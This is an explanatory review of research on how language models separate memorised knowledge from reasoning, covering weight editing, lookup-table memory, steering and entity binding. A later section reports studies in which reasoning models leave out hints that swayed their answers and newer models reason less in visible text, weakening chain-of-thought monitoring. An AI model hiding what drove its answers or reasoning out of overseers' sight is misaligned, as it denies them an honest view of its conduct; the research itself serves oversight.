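Each memorised passage depends on a different combination, so averaging dilutes its contribution to almost nothing, while the contributions to a shared rule add up. Merullo and colleagues describe the memorised contributions as cancelling out, but "diluted" would be more exact, because no contribution is negative in the measure they use.

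The difficulty is the size of the calculation. A table with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs contains 40 million weights, and a full record of its curvature needs a row and a column for each of them, or 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation known as K-FAC:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information matrix, a standard stand-in for curvature. To calculate A, the team records the list of numbers a that enters the table at each token, multiplies every entry by every other, and averages the results over about 20 million tokens. A shows which inputs tend to be active together. G is the same kind of average for the gradients, which show how much the loss would change if each output of the table changed slightly. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. In the example above, G and A together have only 116 million entries.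 The shortcut assumes that the inputs and the gradients vary independently, which is not exactly true.

A and G can each be broken down into perpendicular vectors, called eigenvectors, each with a strength. Pairing a vector u from G with a vector v from A gives one component of the weight table, and multiplying their strengths gives the curvature of that component. If G has strengths of 4 and 1, and A has strengths of 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The editor then keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, which here is 20. With a limit of 60 percent, only the first component stays. The new table is the sum of the components that remain:

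W′ = sum of (uᵀWv) uvᵀ over the pairs that remain

Here uᵀWv is a single number, the amount of that component in the original table W.

The team applied this to two of the three MLP tables in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, with a limit of 60 percent. They tested it on passages from the training data that the model could recite. Given 64 tokens, the original model continued 99.9 percent of these passages correctly for another 48 tokens, compared with 3.4 percent for the edited model. On a separate set of famous quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent.

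A competing method, BalancedSubnet, learns from examples which weights to remove. It cut recitation of the training passages to 6 percent, but the model still recited 60 percent of the quotations. The curvature method therefore worked better on memorised text that nobody had labelled in advance. It still relied on some labels, because the team used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

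The same method had an especially clear effect on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10 percent of its images. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6 percent of these images and the true label for 10.5 percent. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent, so the general rule it had learned often gave the right answer once the memorised labels were removed. Its accuracy on new images also rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

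The language model did not improve in the same way. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, close to the 23.2 of the much smaller, unedited OLMo-2 1B. The edited model could also still recite some memorised text. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length it recited doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased the memories, and expect that further training could bring them back.

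### What survives the edit

The team then gave the edited model tests that had nothing to do with recitation, and compared its scores with those of the original:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

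On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the edit lowered the model's score from 78.0 to 64.8 percent when it answered from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent when it also had the relevant Wikipedia page. The model therefore kept most of its ability to understand the question and find the answer in the text.

One problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, shows a similar split within a single answer. The task is to find the total number of sheep in three cities when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then gave the correct total, 260, but the edited model gave 220.

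The edited model chose the right operations in the right order and did both multiplications correctly, so its only mistake was in the final sum. Not every answer matched the original this closely, and the model's overall GSM8K score fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. On a harder set of university-level questions, its mathematics score also fell, from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent.

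The figures for logic need more caution, because a higher score does not necessarily mean better logic. On a test of true-or-false expressions, the edited model's score rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent. The team gives the example "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True". The edited model answered "False", but on the way it made the same mistake as the original, evaluating "False or not (True)" as true. It reached the right answer only because it then joined the parts with "and" instead of "or".

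The original model also scored too close to chance on some of the tests for its score to fall much. On a test of judging whether arguments are valid, it scored 54 percent, where guessing would get about 50, and the edited model scored 52. The edit clearly damages facts and arithmetic more than it damages logical reasoning, but a model of this size had limited logical ability to lose.

### Why arithmetic and rare facts suffer most

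Arithmetic performance fell further than factual recall, even though arithmetic is usually considered a form of reasoning. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model with 7 billion weights may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. In both cases, most texts would not depend on the weights involved, so those weights would have low average curvature.

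Lindsey and colleagues found an addition-table feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes the first explanation plausible. But both a memorised table and a sophisticated calculation that the model rarely needs could have low curvature. The method sorts weights by how widely the model uses them, which only partly matches the division between facts and reasoning.

Facts show the same split. After the edit, the model was nearly as good as before at naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent relative to the original. This fits the averaging, since weights that help to recall a common fact matter to many of the texts in the sample, while those for a rare fact matter to hardly any. The evidence on frequency is indirect, because the team ordered the types of fact by results from an earlier OLMo model, trained on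 different data, and did not count how often each fact appeared in the edited model's training text.

### Knowledge and reasoning as a continuum

A strict division between knowledge and logic may be the wrong one to look for if a model can store a sum as a fact and a common fact can depend on widely shared weights. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places tasks on a continuum according to how much a model must transform information to answer. Recalling a date needs almost no transformation, a calculation or comparison needs more, and most questions need both recall and transformation.

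They looked for signs of the continuum in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They used linear probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions from each model's activations before it answered. On a science test and a biomedical test that mostly require knowledge, the probes became more accurate in the later layers. On tests of logic and mathematics, the probes for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the accuracy of always choosing the most common option. A natural explanation is that a model can retrieve a fact as it reads the question but has not yet worked out the answer to a problem.

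Qwen fits this pattern less well. Its probe beat the simple baseline by 18 percentage points on the logic test, nearly as much as on the biomedical test (22 points), though far less than on the science test (69 points). A weak probe result also does not show that the information is missing, since the model may hold it in a form the probe cannot read.

Another apparent sign depended on the format of the questions. In the early layers of Qwen, the share of activation numbers close to zero differed across 24 benchmarks, but the differences shrank when the team ended every question with "Answer:". The knowledge tests never differed significantly from the reasoning tests. Wang and colleagues changed nothing inside the models and make no causal claims. They also assigned the benchmarks to the two groups in advance, so the continuum is more a way of organising their results than a finding. The graded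 losses in Merullo's experiment are better evidence for the continuum because the researchers altered the weights.

### Training facts out of a model

Other researchers try to create the separation that ordinary training does not provide. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, propose that removing facts from a model would free its weights for reasoning. They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using 15 facts about which country a city is in.

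During training, a linear probe learned to identify the fact from the activations at layer 20, while the model's weights were adjusted to make the probe less accurate. Training also penalized the model for giving the right answer from memory and rewarded it for giving that answer when the prompt supplied the fact. A further penalty kept its general predictions close to the original model's.

The forgetting worked on these measures. The model went from recalling every fact to recalling none, but still answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the answer. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 6.7 percent, which is one fact in 15 and no better than chance. In a comparison model that had only learned to use the prompt, the probe still reached 88.5 percent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may survive in other layers or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

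The evidence for better reasoning is much weaker. It consists of two GSM8K problems, for which the model began to lay out its answers under headings such as "Step 1". The original model had already solved both correctly, and the study reports no accuracy score for mathematics. The penalty that kept predictions close to the original model's may also have affected how much the model wrote.

The mathematical argument has a similar gap. If the gradients for recalling facts and for reasoning are nearly perpendicular, a small step that makes a model forget facts leaves its reasoning almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11 (0 is perpendicular) between the gradients for recalling facts and for finding answers in a prompt. They did not measure the cosine for mathematics, the skill they hoped to improve, and Merullo's results suggest that arithmetic is among the skills most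 at risk when a model loses its memorised facts.

### Models with a built-in lookup table

Developers can also change the architecture so that a model does not have to store everything in the same weights. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Alexander the Great", into row numbers in very large tables. Each row contains a list of numbers that the model learned during training.

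The same phrase always retrieves the same rows, whatever the text is about, and unrelated phrases sometimes share one. A gate therefore decides how much of the retrieved information to use:

gate = sigmoid(h·k / √d)

Here h is the model's current activation, k is a list of numbers calculated from the retrieved rows, and d is the number of entries in each. Both h and k are rescaled to a standard size. When they match well, the gate moves towards 1 and the module adds the retrieved information to the residual stream. In a text about chocolate bars, the rows retrieved for "the Milky Way" might match poorly, and the gate would stay closer to 0.

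Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens and using the same amount of computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models. In one of them, the team replaced 17 of the 72 selectable MLPs, or experts, in each layer with Engram tables that held 5.7 billion weights in total:

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
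| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about particular people and things (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The last two rows show the smallest gains, although they should show the largest if Engram were simply a store of facts. The team's explanation is that the tables do routine work the early layers would otherwise have to do. An ordinary model may need about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", first representing the country of Wales and only gradually the person. With Engram, activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it, which left more layers for the rest of the problem.

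Cheng and colleagues also switched off the tables in the finished model, which then kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of facts. But the model had never run without the tables during training, so part of the loss may come from the sudden change. It could also have failed to recognise a name and so failed to find facts that its MLPs still held. The researchers concentrated on these two kinds of test because the results for mixed tasks were likely to be noisier, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether reasoning survives.

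Memory cannot replace computation altogether. In smaller experiments, models did best when about 20 to 25 percent of the spare weights went to the tables, and did worse when the share was much larger. Developers have since adopted the design in bigger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in its Engram tables, and according to *NGM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar lookup with a gate. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that Qwen's version still mixes the retrieved information from nearby positions, a step that DeepSeek removed.

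### Keeping facts in a database

An Engram table is separate from the rest of the network, but its rows are lists of numbers that people cannot read, and one row may serve several phrases. Limited-memory language models go further by storing facts as text in a database. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) store each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, place of birth and Ajaccio.

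To build the database, the researchers used GPT-4o to mark the facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model on those examples, and used it to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The resulting database had 54.6 million entries. They then trained new language models on the marked text. Wherever a fact occurred, the model learned to write a database query, but the returned value was excluded from the loss, so training did not directly reward memorising it. When the finished model writes a query, the system finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text.

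Such a model, with 382 million weights, wrote biographies in which 31.9 percent of the factual claims had support in a reference source. The figure was 14.0 percent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and 34.0 percent for Llama-2-7B, which has about 18 times as many weights. The model with the database did about as well as the ordinary one on five tests of general language understanding, so keeping facts in the database did not reduce its linguistic ability.

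The separation also makes it easy to remove a fact from the model, because deleting its entry requires no further training. Zhao and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark for removing information from models. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned the deleted facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. Editing the weights of an ordinary model offers no comparable guarantee, because nobody knows every place where the model stores a fact.

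One weakness is that the model can write a wrong query and retrieve the wrong fact. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later version, replaces written queries with vectors, which can express more than a fixed entity and relation. At 360 million weights, it predicted text better than models trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it matched GPT-4o-mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. The knowledge base supplies many of those answers, so the comparison is between whole systems, not between the facts stored in their weights.

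These models separate only some kinds of knowledge from the weights. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother, in the weights and put only specifics, such as her name, in the database. Their first version did not cover questions that require combining several facts. Grammar, common sense and whatever ability the model has to reason from the retrieved facts still share the same weights.

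## Separating logical validity from plausibility, and calling up reasoning on demand

The strongest AI models now prove major theorems, so language models can reason logically. It is still unclear whether that ability can be separated from what a model knows about the world. The weight edit that made OLMo-2 7B forget memorised text barely changed its scores on logic tests, but the model judged arguments little better than chance even before the edit. Arguments in which logic and knowledge lead to different answers give a clearer test.

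The argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, because if both premises were true, every canine would be both a cat and a dog. (As in traditional logic, this assumes that at least one canine exists.) The conclusion is still false. A model that uses only the form of the argument should accept it, while one that relies on what it has learned about dogs will tend to reject it.

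### How far plausibility sways a verdict

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, to ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models have 4 to 32 billion weights. The syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premise forms and use ten groups of related words, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half of the conclusions are plausible, meaning true in the real world, and half are implausible.

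People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, a bias known as a content effect. Qwen2.5-32B shows the same bias when it has to answer "valid" or "invalid" straight away:

| Argument | Conclusion | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.00% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.92% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.50% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.04% |

To put a number on the content effect, the team averages the two gaps in accuracy:

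content effect = ((100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)) / 2 = 34.81 percentage points, or about 0.348

A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it decides every verdict. All ten models scored above 0, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted only 29 percent of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

Chain of thought removed most of the bias. The effect fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. Only Qwen3-32B, which had little bias to begin with, did not improve (0.064).

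### Two overlapping directions

To see how the models represent the two properties, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations at the last position before the verdict. They averaged them over the arguments a model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

validity direction = mean activation ("valid") − mean activation ("invalid")

They computed a plausibility direction in the same way, from single statements that the model labeled true or false. Both directions are based on the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, so they reflect how the model classifies its inputs rather than the correct answers.

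The team then tried to reverse each verdict. They added the matching direction when the model was going to answer "invalid" or "false", and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid" or "true". This flipped almost every answer when done in late layers, but almost none when done in early layers.

The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.53 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, although the paper's main text gives the lower end as 0.48. For comparison, the team computed directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. These had cosine similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

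The overlap also affected the models' answers, so pushing a model towards "true" can make it call an invalid argument valid. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where the direction from one task flipped more than three quarters of the answers in the other. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the figure was about half.

A simpler explanation for part of the similarity between the two directions could be that "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the team measured both directions just before the model wrote its answer. The low similarity with "harmless", another favourable verdict, counts against a general approval direction, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one shared by "valid" and "true", which are much closer in meaning.

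Models whose directions for validity and plausibility were more similar tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. But chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so it does not seem to work by making the two directions less similar. In the team's plots, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" lie further from the boundary between them after step-by-step reasoning, so a small shift caused by plausibility may no longer be enough to change the model's answer.

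### Removing the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by steering. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged arguments:

| Model | Content effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 → 0.072 | 81.62% → 82.21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 → 0.043 | 86.54% → 96.70% |

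The bias almost disappeared in Qwen2.5-32B, meaning that its mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was plausible. Accuracy hardly changed, so removing the influence of knowledge did not make this model better at logic. Qwen3-14B apparently did improve, but its accuracy of 96.70 is the same as the paper's main results give for this model with chain of thought, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The team chose the layer and the strength because they worked well, which means both rows show best cases.

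It is also unclear what the added vector does. The team says it disentangles validity from plausibility, but because it is the difference between two tasks, it may only strengthen the signal that the task is to judge an argument rather than a fact.

The team suspects that the bias comes from the training data. Most written valid arguments also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments with false premises, and a model may learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same thing. The team did not test this. Earlier, in 2024, Bertolazzi and other colleagues addressed the bias by training models further on syllogisms made of invented words, whose content is neither plausible nor implausible. That approach fits the explanation, but it does not show that ordinary training text causes the bias.

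### Whether there is one logic to extract

Syllogisms test deduction, in which the conclusion must follow from the premises. Induction means generalising from examples, and abduction means inferring the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet street that it has rained. In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) looked for a direction for each kind of reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

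For each problem, they wrote one prompt that supports good reasoning and one that tends to make the model fail. They kept the cases where the first prompt led to a right answer and the second to a wrong one, then trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They used the probe's weights as the direction for that kind of reasoning. Most cosines between the three directions were close to zero.

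Steering with the matching direction raised every score, but the size of the gain depended on how the model chose its tokens. When Llama always took the most probable token, its accuracy rose from 48.95 to 55.22 percent on deduction and from 32.27 to 39.19 percent on abduction. When accuracy was averaged over five randomly sampled answers, it rose by only about 2.5 points on deduction and from 39.01 to 39.10 percent on abduction.

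The results do not show that a model has three separate logics. The three directions come from different datasets, each with its own topics and format, so the probes may have picked up differences between the datasets. Each direction also raised Llama's mathematics score on GSM8K from 76.3 percent to around 78 percent, which looks more like a general improvement than three distinct skills. Steering worked slightly better when Wang and Lei retrained the directions to be more alike while keeping each one close to its own set of features.

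Neither study isolates the rules of inference themselves. The validity direction encodes a judgment about whether an argument is valid, and Wang and Lei's directions encode the difference between successful and failed attempts. A researcher can steer a model along any of these directions without knowing how the model gets from premises to a conclusion.

### Steering a base model to reason

A base model has only learned to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, developers mainly use two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, and training rewards the successful attempts. In distillation, it learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the development of reasoning models at OpenAI as "unlocking" a capability of pretrained models.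 If pretrained models already have the capability, researchers might be able to call it up without changing any weights.

To call up reasoning on demand, researchers first need to know which behaviours to trigger. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares 100 chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, and lists behaviours that steering could target, such as restating the task and testing an idea on an example.

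Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, derived the categories from the activations instead. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 types. For each type, they then trained a direction that makes the base model produce the corresponding behaviour.

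Finally, they ran the base model and the reasoning model side by side. Where both would write the same token, the combined system wrote it. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder identified the type of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the system added the corresponding direction to the base model, which then wrote the token itself. The team measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

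recovery = (steered base model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent, the steered version 95.5 and the reasoning model 97.2, so steering closed about 94 percent of the gap between the base and reasoning models. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, it closed 60 percent. Averaged over three tests and four pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed 76 percent of the gap while acting on only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For four distilled models, the average share of the gap closed was 11 percent.

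Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their directions may instead have failed to capture what the distilled models do. Their categories also lean towards mathematics, the only subject in which they tested the steered models.

The method relied heavily on the reasoning model's guidance, as control experiments showed. In two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28 percent in the 32-billion-weight pair, and in the 1.5-billion-weight pair it made the steered model do worse than the base model alone. So the base model could carry out many of the steps, but it needed another model to choose which step to take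 and when. The method therefore can't call up reasoning from a base model that has no trained counterpart.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that even the individual steps are fully present in the base model. It reports that a direction computed from a base model's activations makes the reasoning model backtrack, that is, return to an earlier step and try again. Neither that direction nor one computed from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. The two models seem to share a representation that only the reasoning model uses to backtrack. This is compatible with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, because they trained their directions specifically to change what the base model writes, and a direction that merely reflects a concept may have no such effect.

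### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Chain of thought is a much simpler way to call up reasoning, and it needs no access to the activations. It also seems to give a readable copy of the model's logic, but only if the model uses the written steps to reach its answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by inserting errors. They took chains of thought that led to correct answers, changed one step (for example, a 2 into a 7), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer depended heavily on the task:

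| Test | Usual accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model usually continued as if the error were not there. The written steps mattered more on tasks that were harder for it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the errors on GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those on the other tests were false statements. But when Jia and Mu swapped the error types, only 6.5 percent of false statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers, compared with 64.5 percent of changed numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic. The BBH figures may be somewhat too high, since human annotators judged that 40 percent of one group of these wrong answers had not followed the error.

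Large reasoning models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the chain of thought, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, so the team used probes that combine activations from many positions.

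On MMLU, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before it could be predicted from the text. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable at about the same rate from the activations as from the text. For GPT-OSS, the gap between activations and text was about half as large on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

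Some of the extra text did reflect the model's reasoning, because backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a great deal. But readers cannot easily tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a chain of thought after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence questioning the setup did not change this rate, while a very similar sentence about a point's coordinates raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.

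Du and colleagues found that steps with a clear effect were rare in the three small Qwen3 models they tested, and language models that read the text could only partly identify them. When long-form reasoning was switched on in Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24 to 61 percent. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins. That goes too far, because each of the 50 attempts still includes all the reasoning that follows. The result fits equally well with a model that needs to reason but can reach the answer by many routes.

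### What the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can affect a model's answer and still omit something else that influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In these early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

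In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but final answers may leave out the hint simply because they are short.

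These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test is also artificial, since it covers only cases where a planted hint changed the answer.

On ordinary questions, clear contradictions are much rarer. Models sometimes answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a reasonable-looking argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports rates of up to 13 percent for some commercial models, but 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it, so these lower figures are compatible with the hint results.

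Newer models may write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation. The post mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text. If the trend continues, researchers will have to look for more of a model's logic in its activations, where it is harder to separate from everything else the model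 is computing.

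## How a model tracks which facts belong together

To reason from several facts, a model has to keep track of which ones belong together. After reading "a green square and a blue circle", it has to track which color goes with which shape, because "a blue square and a green circle" contains the same colors and shapes. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A model has to solve it in its activations, since its weights are the same for both phrases. Facts learned in training pose a different problem, because the model may have stored two of them separately without ever having to combine them.

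### Labels for things mentioned in a prompt

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models label the things they read about. On this account, the activation at each word is the sum of two vectors, one for the concept and one for the label, which they call a binding ID:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| green | "green" + colour label 1 |
| square | "square" + shape label 1 |
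| blue | "blue" + colour label 2 |
| circle | "circle" + shape label 2 |

When asked for the colour of the square, the model selects the colour whose label has the same number as the square's label. If this is right, swapping two labels should swap the facts without changing the concepts.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask where one of them lives. They took the activations at the second country, subtracted those at the first, and averaged the result over 500 samples. Because the countries varied, their own contributions averaged out and left the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their labels. The same can be done with the names:

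| Change | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

The test compares only the two answers that the prompt allows, so a model that was guessing would score about 50 percent. A score near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of labels put each name back with its own country, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

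The labels also work across topics. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Labels from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for labels from the original task and 33 percent for guessing. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and it was more reliable in larger models. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

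The labels seem to encode mostly order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B lists of boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, they found a direction along which the boxes' activations line up from first to last. When they moved Box Z's activation one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and when they moved it two steps, the model answered that it contained the map. The steps were not always exact, and the model sometimes skipped an item or gave the same one twice.

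### Why order is not enough in a long list

These experiments used short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer lists, of up to 20 groups, and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. They studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. All nine models did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten.

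To tell the mechanisms apart, the team ran a model on two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copied the activation at the last position of the altered prompt into the run on the original one, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

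| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism, which points straight at the answer, exists because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea. So a model asked "Who loves tea?" can't find Tim by searching for a name whose activation includes information about tea.

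A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", so the team also copied activations from a prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not output "cod" until they copied the activation from one layer later, by which point the model had retrieved its answer. The earlier activation must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

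Position decided the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of a list of 20, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. There the positional signal spreads over several neighbouring groups, and many of the model's other answers came from groups close to the right one. Feng and Steinhardt had found that a model confuses labels that lie close together, which may be part of the reason. The other two mechanisms give a sharp signal for a single item, and the team combined all three in a formula:

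score of item i = positional bell curve at i + lexical bonus if i = l + reflexive bonus if i = r

l and r are the places that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The bell curve is centred on the place the positional mechanism points to, and is wider when that place is in the middle. On Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone, treated as an exact pointer, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by giving every item the same probability.

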